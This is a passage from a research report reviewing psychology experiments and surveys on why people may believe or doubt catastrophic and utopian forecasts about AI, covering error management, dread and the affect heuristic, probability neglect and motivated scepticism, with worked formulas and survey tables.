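| Orchard | Deadly apple | Sour apple | Yes | Yes, in three studies |
| Bomber | Bomb hits a city | Bomb hits empty fields | No | No, in two studies |
| Falling debris | Lands on a town | Lands on wasteland | Yes | Yes |
| Falling debris | Lands on a town | Lands on wasteland | No | No |
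| Prize draw | Diamond watch | Paperweight | No | No |
| Rainforest | Cure for cancer | Cure for cold sores | No | No, in two studies |
| Straws | Mars bar | No prize | No | No |

People did not think a cancer cure was more likely because it would be welcome. When Harris pooled the watch and rainforest studies, the data were three to eight times as likely if the outcome's value had no effect as if it had one.

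In every story about a good outcome, the time to decide had already passed, and people did not exaggerate dangers under that condition either. The results therefore don't show that people exaggerate dangers but not hopes. The table has no row for a good outcome that someone could still act on. Harris suggests adding a story in which the expedition's leader asks for an estimate before deciding whether to set out. People might then raise the odds, thinking that even a small chance of curing cancer is worth a journey. Promises about AI resemble that missing case, because they bear on decisions about funding and regulation that people have yet to make.

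Harris also concedes that participants may have given higher estimates to persuade the farmer. A participant who wants him to build the fence has a reason to give him an alarming number. In that case the experiment measured the advice people gave, and their private beliefs may have been the same in both groups.

### The cost of each mistake

Fessler's team and Harris explain their findings in much the same way. A person who hears a warning can make two mistakes: believing it when it is false (a false alarm) or ignoring it when it is true (a miss). If p is the probability that the warning is true, then:

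Expected cost of believing it = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
Expected cost of ignoring it = p × cost of a miss

Believing is the cheaper policy when the first figure is lower than the second, which happens when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold for acting on a warning is a probability of 1 / 100, or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it is 50%. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast has a low threshold like the first, and few people would want one that sounded only when a fire was more likely than not.

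In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply this reasoning to evolution and call it error management. They argue that natural selection favours minds that make the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes overall. Their example is an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass. Suppose sticks are nine times as common as snakes, jumping away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and missing a snake does as much harm as losing 50. The animal should then jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. That chance starts at 10%, so it should jump unless a closer look produces evidence more than five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake.

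Haselton and Nettle use "believing" to mean behaving or reasoning as if something were true. Someone who jumps at a 2% chance of a snake can still think, correctly, that it is probably a stick. So a person can follow the threshold formula and be perfectly calibrated. The formula leads to bias only when the seriousness of a mistake changes the person's estimate of the probability, as it seems to have done in the orchard.

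A related formula describes how that could happen. Suppose a person has to report a number and is unsure of the true value. Each point by which the report is too low costs a, and each point by which it is too high costs b. Moving the report up by a small step saves a if the truth lies above it and costs b if the truth lies below. The person should keep moving up until the two balance:

b × P(truth is below the report) = a × P(truth is above the report)

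Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives:

P(truth is below the report) = a / (a + b)

The best report is therefore the a / (a + b) quantile of the person's beliefs, the value with that share of the probability below it. Someone who glances at the half-yellow orchard might think the share of bad trees is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the best report is the middle value, 50%. If guessing too low is four times as bad, then a = 4 and b = 1, and the best report is the 80% quantile, which is 56%, four-fifths of the way from 40% to 60%.

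The range of plausible values matters as much as how bad each kind of error is. Someone who had counted the trees would report the exact share, whatever the apples did to people. But if they found every value from 0% to 40% equally plausible, and underestimating was still four times as bad as overestimating, they would report 32% instead of 20%.

The explanation based on asymmetric losses, where one kind of error does more harm than the other, goes back to Weber's *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994). Weber started with how people interpret verbal probabilities. They take a "slight chance" of skin cancer to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of stomach trouble, and how common each condition is doesn't fully explain the difference. Underestimating the risk of cancer could mean dying for lack of a check-up, while overestimating it means a few unnecessary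 appointments.

This account could explain almost any bias if its supporters could decide after the fact which mistake was worse. Weber answers that it can be tested, because reversing which mistake is worse should reverse the bias. In experiments that support this prediction, participants judged a used car's true value from several estimates, with some acting as the buyer's agent and others as the seller's. Buyers' agents, for whom overpaying is the worse mistake, gave more weight to the low estimates, and sellers' agents gave more weight to the high ones. In Weber's worked example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Weighted for the mechanic's greater expertise, the estimates average $2,150. The buyer's extra weight on the low estimate brings this down to $2,025, and the seller's extra weight on the high one raises it to $2,275.

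Harris uses another bargaining experiment to argue that consequences affect what people believe as well as what they tell others. Buyers and sellers of a truck wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit price. The guesses were optimistic, even though the other side never saw them and participants had nothing to gain by distorting them. When the two sides later revealed their real limits, some participants concluded that their opponents were lying.

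### When the same reasoning favours hope

The threshold formula also applies to promises, where a false alarm means wasted effort and a miss means a lost opportunity. A free breathing exercise that might cure someone's insomnia is worth trying even if it is very unlikely to work, but a family should want much better evidence before spending its savings on a cure. Fessler and colleagues argue that ignoring a true warning could kill our ancestors, while heeding a false one usually wasted some of their time. With benefits, they argue, either mistake could be the worse one. They therefore expect people to have a general bias towards believing warnings but no general bias about promises.

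Weber holds that underestimates tend to be the more harmful mistake for good outcomes too, because hope can lead people to bring the outcome about. Weber cites an experiment by Cohen and Wallsten in which people took words to mean higher probabilities when they described better outcomes. Harris replies that there is no harm to avoid, since nothing bad follows when a good outcome fails to occur. That reply depends on a narrow definition of harm. A patient whose pessimism keeps her out of a trial that would have cured her is worse off. Harris's results are sound for lucky draws, where hope can't affect the outcome, but they don't settle cases where it can.

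Haselton and Nettle side with Weber here, because they count a missed opportunity as a cost. They predict "paranoia about the environment but optimism about the self". Threats from outside deserve easy belief, and so does the idea that one's own efforts will succeed, as long as trying and failing is cheap. They cite a study in which people thought themselves less likely than average to have a car accident when driving but not when riding as a passenger. They also cite an analysis of more than 70 life-satisfaction studies, in which people tended to think their own lives were improving while life in their country was getting worse. (Harris is among those who dispute how much of this personal optimism is real.)

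Some promises deserve more doubt than most warnings. Haselton and Nettle give the example of a woman judging whether a man will stay and help raise a child. She loses a good partner if she wrongly doubts him, but she could end up raising the child alone if she wrongly trusts him. In laboratory studies, women inferred less commitment from men's courtship behaviour than men said they intended by it.

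Haselton and Nettle link a sense of control to optimism, while Harris found that it raised estimates of danger. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Harris's participants estimated how likely the girl was to pick a deadly apple if she wandered in, not how well the fence would work. A person can overestimate both, and the errors would then partly cancel out. Engineers at an AI company could likewise overestimate both the danger of an unguarded system and the effectiveness of their own safeguards. Members of the public who see AI as something other people are doing to them would make only the first error. This is a guess from the theory, since neither Haselton and Nettle nor Harris studied AI.

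### How warnings gain credit and attention

Each listener's slight tendency to believe warnings could grow as people choose whom to trust and which stories to repeat. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, tested the choice of whom to trust. Participants read pairs of product descriptions, supposedly written by employees of the companies selling them, and said which writer was more competent. The descriptions in each pair differed in only one sentence. In the pair about an Amazon trek, one writer mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Of 111 participants, 73% picked the writer who mentioned the leeches, and 22% picked the other.

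Participants also judged the writer who gave a warning more competent when the text was about a computer program (69%) or a stew recipe (56%). Boyer and Parren compared these shares with one-third, because "don't know" was a third possible answer. Hardly anyone chose it, so half is a fairer benchmark, and chance could explain the stew result. In a second study, they replaced the neutral sentences with negative ones that contained no threat, such as a remark that the Amazon is Brazil's poorest region. Participants still chose the writer who gave a warning 60% to 73% of the time, so negativity alone does not explain why that writer seemed more competent.

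In a third study, a writer who warned that a washing machine's fast spin could damage delicate clothes won 67% of the choices against one who said the machine was expensive. The warning writer had no advantage in texts about a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, where earlier readers had seen little difference in danger between the two versions. Boyer and Parren take this to mean that danger produces the effect.

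Usefulness may also contribute. A hiker can do something about leeches but not about a region's poverty, and a guide who gives practical advice shows some expertise. The result should therefore apply best to warnings with specific, usable information. It may also apply to AI executives, who, like the writers in the experiment, describe the dangers of their own product. Critics already complain that apocalyptic talk makes the companies' products seem more powerful, and Boyer and Parren's findings suggest that it could also make the speakers seem more knowledgeable.

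Experiments with news headlines suggest that negative wording attracts attention. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The data covered over 53,000 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

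Those are relative changes to a low rate. On average, 139 of every 10,000 displays led to a click, and one more negative word would raise that to about 142. An editor who tests many headlines will still learn to prefer the negative ones. But a click doesn't show that the reader believed the headline, and the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which express disapproval more often than they warn of danger.

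People also share negative articles more on social media, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024). However, *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) cites evidence that people generally favour positive language and post more on Twitter about happy things than unhappy ones. Even at Upworthy, positive words slightly outnumbered negative ones.

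In 2014, Fessler and colleagues looked for the effects of repeated retelling in urban legends, which are false stories that circulate as true. Seven students who did not know the hypothesis read 220 popular legends and marked whether each described a hazard, a benefit or both. They saw a hazard in 78% of their judgements and a benefit in 24%. For 219 supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world, the figures were 62% and 42%. This fits the idea that warnings spread more easily than promises when nobody can check either. However, Fessler and colleagues accept that frightening stories may survive because people remember them better, whether or not they believe them more.

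### How far this applies to AI

The credulity studies most closely resemble the moment when a person first hears about AI. Someone scrolling through the news may see one headline about extinction and another about the end of cancer, with no argument for either. Fessler's participants judged similarly bare statements, which they took to be news excerpts. If we crudely convert the seven-point scale to a range from 0% to 100%, they rated hazards 62% believable and benefits 56%. A difference of that size could sway a hesitant reader, but it is too small to turn a confident optimist into a believer in catastrophe. Unlike the paired statements, the two headlines also have different evidence behind them, so a reader may have good reason to believe one more than the other.

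The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 tended to think a good outcome more likely than a bad one. They may still be biased towards believing warnings, since nobody knows how they would have answered without any bias. But if they have that bias, other influences or the evidence itself outweigh it.

The orchard studies are difficult to apply to small probabilities. Participants answered in steps of five percentage points, and even those who read about sour apples gave an average of 13% for a grid with fewer than 5% bad trees. Adding 3 points barely changes an estimate of 50% but quadruples an estimate of 1%, and many disagreements about AI catastrophe are about whether the probability is nearer 1% or 10%. The experiments can't show whether the shift stays the same size at such low probabilities.

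Uncertainty could make the effect larger for AI than for apples. Harris's participants could see the whole orchard, so they had to consider only a narrow range of values. People have no such grid showing the odds of an AI catastrophe, and their range of plausible values is much wider. By the quantile formula, they should therefore shift their estimates further, even if mistakes had the same consequences in both cases. However, an event that can happen only once has no observable true probability, so the "truth" in the formula would have to mean something like the estimate a person would reach after studying all the evidence.

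Whether people show the effect would depend on whether they think they can influence the outcome. An office worker who thinks a few companies will decide it is like a participant in the bomber story and would not be expected to inflate the danger. A minister drafting a law, or a researcher advising one, is like a participant whom the farmer has asked for help. Poll respondents could be in either position, depending on whether they think they are being asked for a prediction or given a chance to influence policy.

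Most of these experiments also involved minor precautions, such as giving up kale. Stopping AI development for a decade would delay any cures it could have produced, so a false alarm would do more harm. If a needless halt did a quarter as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent, halting would be justified only when the chance of disaster exceeded 20%, compared with 1% for the smoke alarm. (Whether governments should set their thresholds this way is a separate question.) A person who thinks AI will cure most diseases therefore has a consistent reason to ask for more evidence of danger than someone who expects little from it.

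The evolutionary argument doesn't guarantee that people will be quick to fear AI. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders far more easily than electrical outlets or cars, which now kill many more people. They infer that evolved caution responds to particular dangers that our ancestors met repeatedly. An armed robot may look enough like an ancient enemy to trigger this caution. A program that gradually takes over decisions in banks and ministries has less in common with those dangers, so people may be slower to believe a warning about it.

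## How dread and liking change the judgement of risk and benefit

People fear some technologies far more than you would expect from the number of deaths they cause. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study why. They attributed much of this fear to dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, involuntary and possibly catastrophic. An AI takeover fits that description well. Later researchers found that people's judgement of a technology also depends on whether they generally like or dislike it. Liking a technology can make someone too ready to believe promises about it.

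### How people rate hazards

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a club and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the other groups did, but they rated swimming, surgery and X-rays as riskier.

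The experts' scores followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that Slovic's team took the two to mean the same thing to them. Lay people's scores followed it only moderately, partly because they also considered how bad a bad year could be. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year turned out to be disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. (That figure covers only prompt deaths, so someone who was also thinking of later cancers had reason to go higher.)

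Participants then rated each item on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. The League members' and students' ratings of dread and deadliness, together with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk scores almost perfectly. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

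Many of the scales overlapped. For example, people usually rated hazards they face voluntarily as well known and controllable. Slovic's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. Psychologists now usually call them dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high on dread risk seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, while those high on unknown risk seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power was high on both.

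Annual deaths, which the experts relied on, and dread, which influenced the public, can both mislead. Annual deaths are a good measure of the danger of swimming, but a poor one for a technology whose main danger is a rare disaster. By that measure, the risk of human extinction from AI is zero and would stay at zero until it was too late. Dread can exaggerate risk, because a hazard that people imagine as uncontrollable and catastrophic may still be extremely unlikely. A technology's name can also affect how people judge it. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its risk figures and didn't know which technology they were judging.

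Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied Slovic's approach to AI. They asked about risk, benefit and overall value instead of dread and unfamiliarity, so their results don't place AI on Slovic's two dimensions. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

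The public gave the statement that AI "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 42, compared with 67 for AI supervising our private lives. If dread determined the answers, the destruction of humanity should have had the highest rating. People may have taken likelihood into account, since they thought surveillance likely (+56) and extinction unlikely (−20). But likelihood can't explain their answers when they were asked to assume each development comes true and rate how positive or negative it would be. They still rated the supervision of private life (−51) as more negative than the destruction of humanity (−43).

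Few people would prefer extinction to surveillance if they thought about it, but participants answered quickly. The median person finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, or less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings of statements. Brauner and colleagues accept that such brief statements capture feelings more than careful thought. Perhaps people can easily imagine a stranger reading their messages but can't clearly picture the end of humanity. If so, the most extreme forecast doesn't necessarily arouse the most dread.

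### Small chances and decision weights

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In each case they usually pay more than the average payout, as if a small chance were larger than it is. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains this with decision weights. A decision weight is how much a probability counts when a person chooses. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009), in *Exaggerated Risk*, calculate the weight w of a probability p with this formula:

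w(p) = δp^β / (δp^β + (1 − p)^β)

The number β controls how sharply a person distinguishes between probabilities, and δ moves all the weights up or down. If both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. Suppose instead that β is 0.6 and δ is 0.8, which are invented values that give the usual pattern. A 1% chance then has this weight:

w(0.01) = (0.8 × 0.01^0.6) / (0.8 × 0.01^0.6 + 0.99^0.6) ≈ 0.048

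Under this formula, a person treats a 1% chance almost as if it were 5%. They would value a 1% chance of winning £400 at about £19, although it is worth £4 on average, assuming each extra pound matters equally to them. The formula gives a 99% chance a weight of only 93%.

Kusev and colleagues asked 60 students to choose between sure and uncertain amounts, testing gains and losses separately. The students took the risk in about 80% of choices when the chance of winning was smallest, and avoided it in 90% when the chance of losing was smallest. So they gave too much weight to small chances of both good and bad outcomes.

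The students became more cautious when the team described the same losses as lost luggage that they could insure. Even at high probabilities, 60% of their choices avoided risk, compared with 17% for plain gambles. Describing gains as a refund on an insurance premium made no such difference. This suggests that a concrete story can magnify fears, but it doesn't show that stories leave hopes unchanged. Few people care much about an insurance refund, and they might respond differently to a hope that matters to them, such as a cure.

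The decision weight people give a danger can differ from how likely they believe it is. Someone can correctly think that a danger has a 1% chance of happening and still act as if the chance were 5%. A survey question about the probability of an AI catastrophe would miss this effect, but a question about whether to halt AI development could detect it.

### When feelings crowd out the probability

In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee proposed that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments. Participants imagined taking part in a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, only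 1.43 times as much for a chance 99 times as high. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, participants would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome. Participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. About a third chose the kiss when they were certain to get what they chose, but about two-thirds did when the chance was only 1%. This suggested that people give extra weight to a small chance of something exciting, but the experiment had only 40 participants. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 psychology studies, ran the kiss experiment with about 7,000 people. The effect did not appear, and the results differed very slightly in the opposite direction.

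Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a revised version. They found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and what they would pay to avoid a certain shock. They also asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others also read a gruesome description of the disease.

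| Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

With the plain description, students would pay on average about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. With the gruesome description, the size of the risk made almost no difference to what they would pay. Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this probability neglect, meaning that people concentrate on how terrible an outcome would be and hardly consider how unlikely it is. It differs from the severity effect, in which people raise their estimate of the probability itself. The evidence is thin because only 67 students took part, in four groups of 13 to 20. An earlier version at the University of Chicago showed a similar pattern but was also small.

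Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a study in which people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than against death from any cause, even though the broader policy includes terrorism. A specific cause is easier to picture, which may also be why AI researchers gave slightly higher extinction estimates when the question specified loss of control as the cause.

Probability neglect makes evidence about an outcome's likelihood less persuasive. Suppose a critic shows that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, not 1%. Someone who imagines the catastrophe vividly may still want the same precautions, and so may seem to be ignoring the critic. Neglect can also lead to too little action. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that when a disaster already seems likely, people who neglect probability will undervalue measures that make it somewhat less likely. Someone who is sure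 that AI will kill everyone might see little point in lowering the chance from 90% to 80%, even though this would reduce the risk far more than eliminating a 1% chance.

If strong feelings make people neglect probability, vivid forecasts should get too much weight whether the outcome is good or bad. The parent of a child with leukaemia can picture a cure in detail and may not care much whether its chance is 5% or 50%. Few people feel as strongly about 10% economic growth, although it would change more lives. Among catastrophes, robots shooting people in the street should have a stronger effect than a gradual loss of human control over institutions.

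The evidence for the hopeful half of this prediction is weak. Lotteries show that people overvalue small chances of gain, but not that a more exciting prize increases the effect. The kiss experiment was meant to show that, but its result did not hold up when the experiment was repeated on a large scale. These studies also don't show that only fear has this effect, because none of them compared a cure for cancer with a death from it.

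### One feeling for both risk and benefit

Researchers have found that people who think a technology is risky usually also think it has few benefits. Efendic and colleagues (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, write that this puzzled researchers for a long time, because they expected the two judgements to rise together. That expectation was reasonable, because societies tend to abandon things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain in use, such as surgery and cars, mostly have large benefits.

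In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic proposed that people use one overall feeling about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. Those who like nuclear power rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and those who dislike it do the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, "affect" being their word for a feeling that something is good or bad. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic and others, explains that people use the shortcut because consulting a feeling is easier than weighing many reasons, especially when a question is complicated or they have little energy to think.

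Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. If the link between the two judgements came from careful reasoning, time pressure should have weakened it, but the link became stronger.

In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to change their overall feeling about a technology. The three technologies, according to Slovic (2009) in *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, were nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who learned that a technology had greater benefits also judged its risks to be lower, and people who learned that its risks were greater judged its benefits to be lower, although the information didn't mention the second quality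 in either case. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* gives the original correlation between judged risk and judged benefit as −0.74, where −1 is a perfect negative straight-line relation and 0 is no straight-line relation. Efendic's team repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relation for all three technologies.

A feeling may not be the whole explanation. Someone who hears that a power plant is very safe might reasonably infer that competent people run it and that it will supply electricity reliably. Others may take "benefit" to mean what remains after subtracting the harm, in which case new information about risk should change their answer. Both explanations fit the information experiment, but neither readily explains why time pressure strengthened the link.

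The affect heuristic can bias people towards either extreme forecast. A person who loves their AI assistant may examine warnings about AI too harshly and promises too gently, while a person who resents AI for filling the internet with bad writing may do the opposite. Neither feeling is strong evidence about whether AI will cure cancer or end humanity.

### Why greater capability should raise both

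An AI system that can design a drug against a new virus has much of the knowledge needed to design the virus. Evidence that transformative AI is coming should therefore raise the estimated probability of both utopia and catastrophe, unless it also shows whether AI will turn out well or badly.

Here are three invented people whose forecasts follow the formula from the beginning of the report, in which T is the arrival of transformative AI:

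| | P(T) | P(good given T) | P(bad given T) | P(good) | P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 40% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Omar | 80% | 40% | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| Lena | 80% | 15% | 40% | 12% | 32% |

Ruth and Omar disagree only about whether transformative AI will arrive, and Omar's probabilities for both utopia and catastrophe are four times hers. Omar and Lena agree about its arrival but disagree about whether people can control it, so he gives utopia a higher probability than she does and catastrophe a lower one. In a survey, the two probabilities would be positively correlated among many people like Ruth and Omar but negatively correlated among many like Omar and Lena, although all of them reasoned correctly and none relied on a feeling.

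A negative correlation between the judged risks and benefits of AI doesn't prove that people are using the affect heuristic, because they may have thought about whether AI is controllable and come to different conclusions. A positive correlation isn't proof of good reasoning either, since people who have heard a lot of excited talk about AI may expect both more harm and more benefit from it.

### What surveys of AI have found

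Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and found that people who judged AI riskier tended to judge it less beneficial. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among AI experts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so judged risk would account for about 41% of the differences in judged benefit among the public, but only 9% among experts. An earlier paper on the same public sample, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also compared the 71 statements with one another and found that those rated riskier tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.52.

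The individual statements show where the groups differ:

| Within ten years, AI… | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Public: risk | Public: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | 30 | 58 | 43 | 12 |
| can recreate itself | 60 | 19 | 52 | −13 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 9 | 61 | −22 |
| drives cars independently | −11 | 55 | 36 | 22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 | −33 | 57 | −24 |

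The public thought AI that can recreate itself was risky and useless. The experts thought it was even riskier, but still somewhat useful. The public also rated self-optimising AI as both risky and useful, so the emotional pattern is only a tendency. Each statement had only about 25 expert ratings, so small differences between the groups mean little.

Participants each rated a random selection of statements, which complicates comparisons between them. One participant might get several grim statements, such as AI destroying humanity, while another gets mostly pleasant ones about health. The first would have a higher average for risk and a lower one for benefit even if both felt the same about AI. This alone would produce some negative correlation between risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could remove most of the problem by subtracting each statement's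 average rating before comparing people.

In the same study, benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's overall verdict on AI developments, and about three times as much in the experts' verdict. This goes against the idea that people judge AI mainly by its dangers. But participants rated benefit by how useful a development would be and gave their overall verdict by how positive it would be, and many may have treated these as nearly the same thing.

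*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that measured perceived benefits and risks separately. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with four statements about AI's benefits to society and four about its dangers. In the United Kingdom, agreement averaged 4.37 for benefits and 5.39 for risks. In France the averages were 4.25 and 5.43, and in Germany 4.25 and 4.91. All six averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the average respondent in these countries leaned towards thinking AI both beneficial and dangerous.

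Two of the statements come close to the extreme forecasts. British respondents agreed more that unchecked AI "could pose existential threats to humanity" (5.60) than that AI will help humanity deal with such threats (4.24), a gap of 1.36 points. But "could" is much easier to accept than "will". The gap was 1.53 points in France, where the wording was also "could", and 0.88 in Germany, where both statements used "will". Other national differences may explain the smaller German gap, but it would be unwise to take the whole British gap as a sign that people believe warnings more easily.

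Jungherr and colleagues studied who supports the military use of AI. As they expected, people who saw more benefits in AI supported its military use more. They had also predicted that people who saw more risks would support it less, but these people supported it slightly more, after accounting for perceived benefits and other attitudes. The team suggests that some people may see AI as powerful, and therefore as both promising and dangerous, or that people who fear AI may not want to face an enemy who has it when their own army does not. The first explanation resembles the difference between Ruth and Omar. In either case, seeing danger in AI didn't lead people to reject it altogether, as a single overall feeling would.

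Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans to rate their fear of AI and their hope for it separately, each from 0 to 10. They then subtracted one from the other to get a single hopefulness score. This hides the distinction that matters here, because someone who rated both at 9 gets the same score of zero as someone who rated both at 1.

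The team also compared the public with 100 prominent people in AI whom *Time* magazine had selected. The public worried about AI getting out of control and saw few benefits, while the prominent people saw many benefits and emphasised regulation. But the researchers took the prominent people's views from published interviews, where people may choose which hopes and fears to mention.

### Do experts follow the logic and the public its feelings?

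AI researchers may be more likely than other people to connect the benefits and dangers of AI, because their work involves thinking about its capabilities. In the 2023 researcher survey, people who gave high probabilities to very bad outcomes often gave high probabilities to very good ones too. The experts Slovic studied also judged hazards without regard to dread. A member of the public who has never considered what capabilities an AI system would need to cure a disease has little to go on except a general impression.

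Brauner's experts, like the public, tended to rate a development as less useful when they rated it as riskier, though less consistently. The 2023 survey asked researchers for probabilities, while Brauner's participants rated how useful and risky each development would be, and this difference in format may explain the different results better than expertise does. A fair comparison would ask both experts and the public how likely transformative AI is, how likely each extreme outcome is overall, and how likely each is if transformative AI arrives.

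Moreira and colleagues' data allow an easier first check. They released the separate ratings and measured how much each participant knew about AI. If knowing more about AI makes people connect its promise with its danger, fear and hope should be less opposed among the participants who know more.

An experiment like Finucane's would be more conclusive, because feeling and logic can move people's estimates of AI risk in opposite directions. Researchers could show half of each group a report that an AI system has designed a successful drug, and then ask everyone about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and, if it does, a 40% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The overall chances are then 20% for utopia and 5% for catastrophe. If the report raises the chance of transformative AI to 60% and changes nothing else, the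 overall chances should rise to 24% and 6%. Someone who relies on a general liking for AI would feel warmer towards it after reading about the drug, and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 5% instead of raising it to 6%.

A careful reader could also conclude from the report about the drug that people are good at steering AI, which would be a legitimate reason to think catastrophe less likely. The researchers would therefore have to ask participants again how likely catastrophe would be if transformative AI arrived, and ask for their reasons. They could also rush some participants. If experts gave the logical answer when they had time but the emotional one when rushed, their training would be helping them correct a first feeling they share with everyone else.

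## Wishful thinking, vested interests and doubt about unwelcome forecasts

If people tend to believe what they want to believe, they should be too quick to doubt catastrophic forecasts, such as AI killing everyone, and too quick to accept utopian ones, such as AI curing cancer. The experiments on warnings suggest the opposite. Psychologists have good evidence that people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, but much weaker evidence that wanting something makes people think it more likely.

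### Checking bad news twice

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a well-known experiment on this in 1992. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant wetted a strip of test paper with saliva and watched for it to turn green. Ditto and Lopez had told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

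Participants who hoped for green took longer to accept the result and were more likely to retest themselves. Ditto and Lopez called this motivated scepticism, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones.

A sensitive smoke alarm gives false alarms so that it won't miss a fire, but the same reasoning can't explain this result. Someone mainly worried about missing a disease would watch the strip longer when green meant illness, but the participants watched longer when it meant health. Part of their behaviour may still have been reasonable, because a person who feels well has some reason to doubt a test result that indicates illness, and surprising results are usually worth checking.

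According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. Any supporting evidence is enough for a yes to the first question, and any flaw is enough for a no to the second. Nearly every forecast about advanced AI has some evidence behind it but no proof, so a person can accept a forecast of utopia and reject one of catastrophe, or the reverse, without saying anything false about either.

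Uneven checking distorts conclusions even if each check is sensible. Suppose a medical test gives the wrong result one time in ten, and a patient accepts good news at once but repeats the test after bad news, believing the second result whatever it is. If the errors are independent, the chances of a wrong conclusion are:

If the patient is ill: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19
If the patient is healthy: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

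A single test would have a 10% chance of missing an illness and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm. Because this patient repeats the test only after bad news, a missed illness becomes far more likely than a false alarm. Repeating the test after both results, or after neither, would fix this.

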